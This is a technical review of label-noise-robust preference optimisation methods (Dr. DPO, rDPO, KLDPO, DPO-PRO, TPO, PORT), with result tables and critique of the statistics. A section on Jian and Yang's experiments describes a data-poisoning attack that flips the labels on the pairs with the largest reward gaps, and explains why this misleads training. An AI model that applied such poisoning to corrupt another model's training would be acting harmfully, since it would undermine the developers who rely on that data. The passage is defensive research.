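Averaged over many random batches, the reweighting is milder than log b, because the pair with the highest loss differs from batch to batch. At a temperature near zero, a pair whose loss exceeds that of a fraction u of the dataset has the highest loss in its batch with probability u^(b−1). Its average weight is therefore b·u^(b−1) times the uniform weight. The KL divergence of these average weights from uniform is log b − 1 + 1/b, which is 3.86 for batches of 128.

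Small batches also limit how far Dr. DPO can downweight pairs with flipped labels. If every pair in a batch is flipped, normalization gives those pairs the full weight of the batch at any temperature. For flip rate ε and batch size b, the flipped share of the total weight therefore cannot fall below ε^b. At a flip rate of 40%, this minimum is 16% for batches of two, 2.6% for batches of four, and negligible for batches of 16.

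The weights depend on the set of pairs over which the code normalizes them, which may be smaller than the batch reported in the paper. The Dr. DPO pseudocode takes the logarithm of the mean of exp(−ℓ/β′) over the losses in memory. If a batch is split across devices or passes, each mean covers only part of it unless the developer adds code to combine them. Kim and colleagues list two pairs per device and four passes per update for their UltraFeedback runs. With the published pseudocode, their Dr. DPO baseline would have normalized the weights over only two pairs at a time.

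Xu and colleagues noticed this problem and gathered the losses from all devices before computing KLDPO's weights. They say this makes the mean loss less noisy, but the mean cancels when the weights are normalized, so gathering helps only if the normalizing sum also runs over all devices. Gathering also doesn't combine losses from separate passes. In their emotion experiments, one GPU processed each batch of 64 in two passes, which lowers the limit from log 64 to log 32 unless the code stores the first set of losses.

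### Tuning on noisy labels

In practice most developers would try several values and keep the one that does best on held-out comparisons, whose labels usually come from the same annotators. With uniform flips, a model with true accuracy A has a measured accuracy of

ε + (1 − 2ε)A.

The best setting still has the highest expected score, but the differences between settings shrink. At a flip rate of 40%, true accuracies of 62% and 64% become 52.4% and 52.8%. With 2,000 held-out pairs, each measurement has a standard error of 1.1 points, so the test would often pick the wrong setting.

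Choosing settings by held-out loss biases the choice toward those that produce small margins, such as a large label-only radius or a high β′. This is because label flips at rate ε raise the expected loss on a pair with margin m by εm.

Style-driven errors can make the test misleading. In the earlier example of 100 pairs, the longer response is always worse, but annotators chose it 70 times. A model that always picks the longer response is wrong every time but agrees with 70% of the labels, compared with 30% for a model that always picks the better response. Tuning on these labels would select the setting whose model learned the bias most strongly.

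Researchers who inject noise can avoid this by testing on clean labels. Wu, Qian and colleagues keep their evaluation rankings clean at every noise level, and Wu and colleagues flip only training labels. A radius tuned on clean labels uses information that a developer with only noisy labels would lack.

A small audit can help set the radius. If careful reviewers relabel 400 random pairs and find 40 errors, the estimated flip rate is 10% with a standard error of 1.5 points. The 95% interval, about 7% to 13%, corresponds to a KL radius between 0.07 and 0.14. Reviewers will also disagree with some honest choices between similar responses, so using the raw disagreement rate would make the radius too large.

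### Adaptive settings

Wu and colleagues leave adaptive robustness to future work, as do Wu, Qian and colleagues. Some methods from 2025 and 2026 already make robustness partly adaptive. The majority-vote variant of Dr. DPO lowers the temperature on questions with a close vote, and RE-PO updates its estimate of each annotator's reliability during training. TPO allows a different label radius for each group, but the developer still has to supply each radius.

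KLDPO could adapt its temperature with little extra work. Xu and colleagues derive the equations that link the multiplier λ to a chosen radius, and solving them for the 128 losses in a batch takes only a one-dimensional search. With a fixed KL radius of 0.105, the temperature would be about 0.02 when the standard deviation of the losses is 0.01, and about 1.5 when the standard deviation is 0.7. A developer would probably also want a minimum temperature, so that the adversary does not reweight pairs because of meaningless differences in loss at the start of training.

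## Results on preference data with injected noise

Nobody knows exactly which labels in a real preference dataset are wrong, so researchers usually test robustness by deliberately reversing some training labels. They then check how well the trained model ranks pairs with unreversed labels, or use a reward model or another language model to judge its answers.

### Dr. DPO and the flip-rate corrections

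Wu and colleagues trained the language model Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic HH after randomly swapping the chosen and rejected responses in up to 40% of pairs. In the table, accuracy is the percentage of test pairs that the model ranks as the annotator did. The win rate is how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answer to the dataset's chosen response.

| Method | Accuracy, no flips | 20% flips | 30% flips | 40% flips | Win rate, no flips | Win rate, 40% flips |
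|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.63 | 61.28 | 58.54 | 55.23 | 54.36 | 49.00 |
| cDPO | 63.48 | 61.48 | 58.69 | 55.31 | 51.46 | 45.68 |
| rDPO | 64.37 | 62.53 | 60.56 | 57.11 | 52.15 | 53.54 |
| Dr. DPO | 66.22 | 64.19 | 62.65 | 58.83 | 56.67 | 61.65 |

Dr. DPO has the highest accuracy in every column, but its lead over rDPO is about 2 points with or without flipped labels. When the share of flipped labels rises from 0 to 40%, accuracy falls by 7.4 points for Dr. DPO, 7.3 for rDPO, 8.2 for cDPO and 8.4 for DPO. IPO, which uses a squared loss and does not account for noise, reaches 61.45% at 30% flips, ahead of rDPO.

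Wu and colleagues attribute Dr. DPO's higher starting point to wrong labels already in Anthropic HH, and note that rDPO also worked best there with an assumed flip rate of 10%. If these existing errors resemble random flips, they can explain only part of the gain. Dr. DPO gained 2.6 points over DPO on the original data, more than the 2.4 points DPO lost when 20% of labels were flipped. Dr. DPO would have to be very good at undoing the effect of errors to gain that much from doing so, yet it lost 2.0 points itself at 20% flips. Faster learning may account for some of the gain, since Dr. DPO was already ahead of DPO early in training. The existing errors could also be of a kind that Dr. DPO handles better than random flips.

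The order was similar with a larger model, Llama 2 13B, where the win rates were 63.7% for Dr. DPO, 60.5% for rDPO, 59.1% for DPO and 53.5% for cDPO. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 compared the models' answers directly, Dr. DPO was the only method to beat DPO both with no pairs flipped and with 40% of pairs flipped.

#### A win rate that rises with noise

Dr. DPO's win rate is 5 points higher with 40% of labels flipped than with none, even though its accuracy is 7.4 points lower. This is strange because random flips add no information about what makes an answer good. Wu and colleagues present the 61.65% win rate as a success and don't explain the rise.

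Weakening the labels in Anthropic HH could help if training on them leads to answers that GPT-4 rates lower, but DPO and cDPO should then have improved too, and both lost more than 5 points. The improvement could also be due to chance. A 5-point difference between two win rates is about two standard errors if GPT-4 judged 800 answers from each model, and less if it judged fewer. This estimate leaves out variation between training runs, which can only be measured by repeating them.

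Dr. DPO's most striking result is its 12.7-point lead over DPO at 40% flips. If its win rate had stayed level instead of rising, the lead would have been 7.7 points.

### A comparison that rDPO wins

Jian and Yang compared DPO, rDPO, Dr. DPO and the label-only part of TPO on the same poisoned data, using Llama 3.2 1B and short texts expressing emotions. For each prompt, they sampled eight completions, scored them with a mixture of fear and anger rewards, and paired the best with the worst. They dropped pairs with small reward gaps. The original labels therefore all agree with the reward, and few pairs are near-ties. They then flipped between 10% and 40% of the training labels and measured accuracy on clean test pairs.

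With random flips in the emotion data, rDPO did best, while TPO generally beat DPO and was competitive with Dr. DPO. On Anthropic HH, Dr. DPO beat rDPO. The emotion data fit rDPO's assumptions more closely because their only errors are uniform flips, whereas Anthropic HH also contains its annotators' mistakes and disagreements.

rDPO won despite a restricted search. Jian and Yang tried assumed flip rates of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.2, so rDPO could not use the correct rate when they flipped 25% or more. As the earlier calculation of target margins showed, guessing too low does rDPO little harm.

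#### Flipping the clearest pairs

In a second attack, Jian and Yang flipped the pairs with the largest reward gaps, the opposite of mislabeling near-ties. Dr. DPO did well at low poisoning rates, but TPO beat every other method at higher rates. Jian and Yang suggest that TPO benefits from its penalty on large positive margins.

A small example shows why the rate matters so much. Suppose 40 of 100 pairs have a reward gap of 3 and the other 60 have a gap of 1. The model has a single coefficient for the reward, and at the start of training each pair pushes on it in proportion to the pair's gap. If the attacker flips 10 of the wide-gap pairs, the correct labels push with total strength 150 and the wrong ones with 30. The model therefore learns the right ranking, so the flipped pairs soon have very negative margins and Dr. DPO gives them little weight.

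If the attacker flips all 40 wide-gap pairs, the correct labels push the model with a strength of 60 and the wrong ones with a strength of 120. The model then first learns the reverse ranking, even though 60% of the labels are correct, and Dr. DPO reduces the weight of the correct labels. TPO also learns the wrong ranking in this example, but it limits how confident the model becomes.

#### Dr. DPO on clean emotion data

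Jian and Yang also trained models without flipping any labels, using three random seeds. On test data like the training data, Dr. DPO was less accurate than DPO.

| Model | DPO | Dr. DPO | Label-only part of TPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 86.9 | 84.8 | 85.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 88.8 | 84.2 | 89.8 |

The standard deviations across seeds for DPO and Dr. DPO are all below 0.8 points, so Dr. DPO's losses of 2.1 and 4.6 points are probably real. This supports Wu and colleagues' explanation for Anthropic HH, since Dr. DPO gained on data that probably contain errors and lost on data that contain none. However, the two datasets differ in many other ways. Dr. DPO raised accuracy for the worst-off group of texts from 77.8% to 81.4% on Qwen but lowered it from 86.2% to 81.0% on Llama.

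The choice of training method made little difference to general abilities. When Llama 3.2 1B was trained on UltraFeedback prompts with a reward model's labels, its average score on the Open LLM Leaderboard was 28.3 with DPO, 29.0 with Dr. DPO and 28.8 with TPO.

### DPO-PRO and noise in soft preferences

Kim and colleagues trained Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, on UltraFeedback. They treated the preferences of a reward model, Eurus 7B, as the truth. If Eurus gives the first response a probability q* of winning, the training preference at noise level α is

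q_α = (1 − α)q* + α(1 − q*).

This formula gives the probability that would result from flipping labels at rate α, but DPO-PRO receives that probability directly rather than individual wrong labels. At α = 0.3, the majority label is still correct for every pair.

The table gives the percentage of answers that beat the dataset's chosen response, according to Eurus and to GPT-4o-mini.

| Method | Eurus, no noise | Eurus, α = 0.3 | Eurus, α = 0.6 | GPT-4o-mini, no noise | GPT-4o-mini, α = 0.3 | GPT-4o-mini, α = 0.6 |
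|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 29.80 | 28.23 | 21.77 | 43.77 | 36.19 | 26.97 |
| Dr. DPO | 29.40 | 29.14 | 21.36 | 44.85 | 38.84 | 25.51 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | 32.56 | 27.76 | 22.02 | 43.24 | 35.17 | 28.75 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.03 | 31.31 | 27.70 | 23.21 | 41.71 | 33.33 | 28.98 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 27.20 | 27.04 | 24.06 | 40.33 | 33.54 | 27.97 |

Kim and colleagues write that DPO-PRO beats the baselines at all noise levels on the measures based on Eurus. But in their results at α = 0.3, Dr. DPO and DPO both beat DPO-PRO at every radius. Their average Eurus scores at that level are also higher, at 754 for Dr. DPO and 729 for DPO, compared with 713 for the best version of DPO-PRO. GPT-4o-mini's judgments also favor Dr. DPO at α = 0.3, and they don't confirm DPO-PRO's lead on the data without noise.

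The Eurus scores run to several hundred points, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns a gap of 10 points into a preference of 99.995%. Unless Kim and colleagues rescaled the scores first, nearly every q* would be close to 0 or 1, where DPO-PRO is almost the same as DPO. The spread from 27.2% to 32.6% without noise would then mostly be variation between runs.

#### When most labels would be wrong

At α = 0.6, a true preference of 90% becomes 42%, so the training data favour the worse response. The noise reverses the preference in this way on every pair, and all the training preferences lie between 40% and 60%. A method that learns them accurately learns the wrong ranking, and without extra information it can do no better than learn nothing from them.

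With ρ = 0.1, DPO-PRO's target margin is zero for preferences between about 35% and 65%, a range that covers the whole dataset. The loss is therefore lowest when the model keeps its reference model's relative preferences on every pair. At ρ = 0.03, the target is also zero unless the true preference is above 93% or below 7%, and at ρ = 0.008 it is zero unless the true preference is above 72% or below 28%. The Eurus win rate falls as ρ decreases, from 24.1% at ρ = 0.1 to 22.0% at ρ = 0.008, just above DPO's 21.8%.

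DPO-PRO's lead at 60% noise therefore shows that it limits the damage from bad data, but doesn't show that it can recover the true preferences. Limiting the damage is useful to a developer who might unknowingly buy such data. A developer who knew that most labels were wrong would reverse them all, reducing the noise to 40%.

The study includes neither cDPO nor rDPO. cDPO would have been an informative baseline because it also shrinks margins, but without using the strength of each preference.

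#### The public-health task

In their second experiment, Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on the health-worker task described earlier. The dataset had 9,500 pairs of rules for 190 instructions, such as prioritizing young mothers with low incomes. GPT-4o-mini supplied the preferences. It also judged the results by comparing each new rule's simulated outcome with that of a rule from the training data.

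| Noise | DPO | Dr. DPO | DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0% | 40.0% | 35.3% |
| α = 0.3 | 45.0% | 54.8% | 63.9% |

Adding noise to the training data raised DPO-PRO's win rate by 29 points and Dr. DPO's by 15. It also reversed the methods' ranking, which Kim and colleagues take as evidence of robustness. But a robust method should lose little from noise, and the theory gives no reason to expect it to gain.

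Knowing the size of the test set would help to interpret the 29-point rise. If the judge compared rules for all 190 instructions, the rise is far too large to be chance in the evaluation. With 20 instructions, it would be just under two standard errors. Three of the six win rates are multiples of 5%, as they would be with 20 instructions.

### Near-ties and misplaced winners

Most of these experiments inject errors without regard to how similar the responses are. The listwise study by Wu, Qian and colleagues is an exception. Its rankings come from the ratings of four responses to each UltraFeedback prompt. Near-tie corruption swaps the two adjacent responses with the closest ratings, and top-rank corruption moves a lower-ranked response to first place.

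The table shows Kendall's τ between the model's ranking and the clean ranking. τ is 1 for identical rankings, 0 on average for random ones and −1 for reversed ones. The percentages show how much of the training rankings was corrupted. The second method is the worst-case reweighting of Mandal and colleagues, and the third is that of Xu and colleagues.

| Model and corruption | DPO | Total variation, ρ = 0.1 | KLDPO, τ = 1 | Listwise | Robust listwise, ρ = 0.05 |
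|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, none | 0.298 | 0.282 | 0.277 | 0.288 | 0.276 |
| 0.6B, near-tie 40% | 0.266 | 0.270 | 0.267 | 0.268 | 0.274 |
| 0.6B, near-tie 100% | 0.261 | 0.244 | 0.246 | 0.244 | 0.262 |
| 0.6B, top-rank 40% | 0.244 | 0.229 | 0.263 | 0.243 | 0.251 |
| 0.6B, top-rank 100% | 0.036 | 0.024 | 0.031 | 0.119 | 0.154 |
| 8B, none | 0.316 | 0.338 | 0.331 | 0.362 | 0.347 |
| 8B, near-tie 40% | 0.291 | 0.319 | 0.318 | 0.348 | 0.356 |
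| 8B, near-tie 100% | 0.281 | 0.310 | 0.310 | 0.322 | 0.327 |
| 8B, top-rank 40% | 0.302 | 0.282 | 0.296 | 0.321 | 0.329 |
| 8B, top-rank 100% | 0.039 | −0.056 | −0.016 | 0.103 | 0.146 |

Near-tie errors do little damage. Even when every training ranking has its closest neighbours in the wrong order, DPO loses less than 0.04 at either size. The robust listwise loss gains 0.005 to 0.018 over the ordinary listwise loss under near-tie corruption but loses 0.012 to 0.015 on clean data.

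Differences this small may be noise. On clean data with the smaller model, the robust loss with ρ = 0.1 scores 0.284 in the main results but 0.261 in the sweep over radii. The sweep's percentages are consistent with 300 test prompts, which would give each score a standard error of about 0.03. Comparing methods on the same prompts removes some of this error but none of the variation in training. With a different model, Qwen2.5-7B, DPO's score even rose from 0.333 on clean data to 0.365 with 40% near-tie corruption.

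Corrupting the top rank of every list has clearer effects. DPO's score falls almost to zero because the chosen response in every pair should not have won. The listwise loss does better because much of each ranking is still right. If the promoted response is picked at random from the lower three, an average of four of the six pairwise orderings remain correct. With the smaller model, using whole rankings adds 0.083 to DPO's score, and the robust correction adds another 0.035. With the larger model, the gains are 0.064 and 0.043.

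This experiment also tests worst-case reweighting on wrong labels, which the distribution-shift studies of these two methods didn't do. On the 8-billion-parameter model, both reweightings beat DPO by between 0.015 and 0.029 on clean data and with near-tie errors. With top-rank corruption of every list, they did worse than DPO, by 0.095 for total variation and 0.055 for KLDPO. This agrees with the theory that extra weight on badly fitted pairs has little effect when the errors are near-ties and hurts when they are large. The results for the smaller model are less consistent, and at 40% top-rank corruption KLDPO had the best score of all the methods.

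Wu, Qian and colleagues did not test Dr. DPO, cDPO or rDPO, so their results don't show whether lowering the weight of badly fitted pairs or assuming a flip rate would have worked better.

#### Flips that depend on the reward gap

In *PORT*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) test both uniform label flips and Bradley–Terry noise, which causes more errors when the two responses are close in reward. Under Bradley–Terry noise, a label is correct with probability σ(αΔr), where Δr is the reward gap. At α = 0.5, annotators choose the worse response 27% of the time when the gap is 2 and 48% of the time when it is 0.2.

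DPO's logistic loss already models label errors that follow the Bradley–Terry model, so DPO handles them easily. Halving α has the same effect on these labels as doubling DPO's β, so a developer could compensate by tuning β. A fair test of a robust method on this noise should therefore also tune β for the DPO baseline.

PORT, a method from Zhu and colleagues, weights individual tokens (words or word fragments) instead of pairs. They argue that a rejected response often contains correct steps and a chosen one can contain errors. In each batch, the method ranks all tokens by the probability the model gives them. It then computes a weight at each position from the difference between the rejected token's rank and the chosen token's. Zhu and colleagues report consistent improvements over methods that treat each response as a whole on the preference benchmarks Anthropic HH and AlpacaFarm.

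The theory behind the weights assumes that swapping the two responses in a pair leaves its weight unchanged, but the swap reverses the sign of the difference in ranks. A wrong label can therefore change the weights meant to protect against it.

### Errors that nobody injected

The original Anthropic HH labels contain natural errors, but nobody knows how many or where they are. Wu, Qian and colleagues ran an experiment that comes closer to a controlled test. The model being trained wrote two or four answers to each prompt, and Eurus ranked them. Eurus also makes mistakes, and ranking four answers gives it more chances to make them. GPT-4 then compared the trained model's answers with the dataset's chosen responses.

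With four answers per prompt, the robust loss raised the GPT-4 win rate from 5.9% to 10.5% on the 0.6-billion-parameter model and from 23.8% to 28.9% on the 8-billion-parameter model. These percentages correspond to about 256 prompts, so wins rose from 15 to 27 and from 61 to 74. The first increase is about two standard errors and the second just over one. Neither estimate accounts for the fact that these are the best results from the two or three radii the researchers tried.

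The most effective radius was 0.02 for the smaller model and 0.05 for the larger. With two answers per prompt and a radius of 0.05, the smaller model scored 7.1%, slightly below the 7.8% it scored without a robust correction. The experiment suggests that a mild label-only correction can help with a reward model's natural errors, but it doesn't identify which errors those are.

### Judges, tuning and repeated runs

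In several of these experiments, the same model supplies the correct labels and judges the methods. Eurus does both in the main DPO-PRO experiment, and GPT-4o-mini does both in the public-health task. This measures recovery from the added noise well enough. But if Eurus favours long answers, the experiment treats that bias as correct, and a method that learns to write long answers scores well. A second judge helps, as the disagreement between Eurus and GPT-4o-mini about DPO-PRO shows, although two judges can share a bias.

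The amount of tuning also differs. Jian and Yang gave each robust method in the poisoning test three settings and chose among them on clean validation labels, which at least treats those methods equally. Kim and colleagues report three radii for DPO-PRO and one result for each baseline. The best of three equally good settings would score about 0.85 standard errors above their average by chance alone. Wu, Qian and colleagues tuned the two worst-case reweightings on the smaller model with 40% near-tie corruption, then used the same values everywhere, including under top-rank corruption.

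Few of the noise results come with error bars. Jian and Yang report standard deviations over three seeds for their clean and shifted data, but the tables of Wu and colleagues, Kim and colleagues, and Wu, Qian and colleagues give a single figure for each setting. In each of the latter three studies, a method improved after the researchers corrupted its training data. These improvements roughly indicate how much the results can vary for reasons unrelated to robustness, and they are as large as many of the differences between methods.

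Random flips also favour some methods by design, since rDPO assumes them and they leave Dr. DPO's minimizer unchanged at its default temperature. None of the noise models in these experiments depends on length or any other feature of style. A test of length-dependent noise would be easy to build from UltraFeedback, whose ratings identify the better response. It would reverse labels only where the worse response is longer, and compare the result with a dataset that has the same number of random flips. Since the overall flip rate is the same, any difference would come from the direction of the errors and which pairs they affect.
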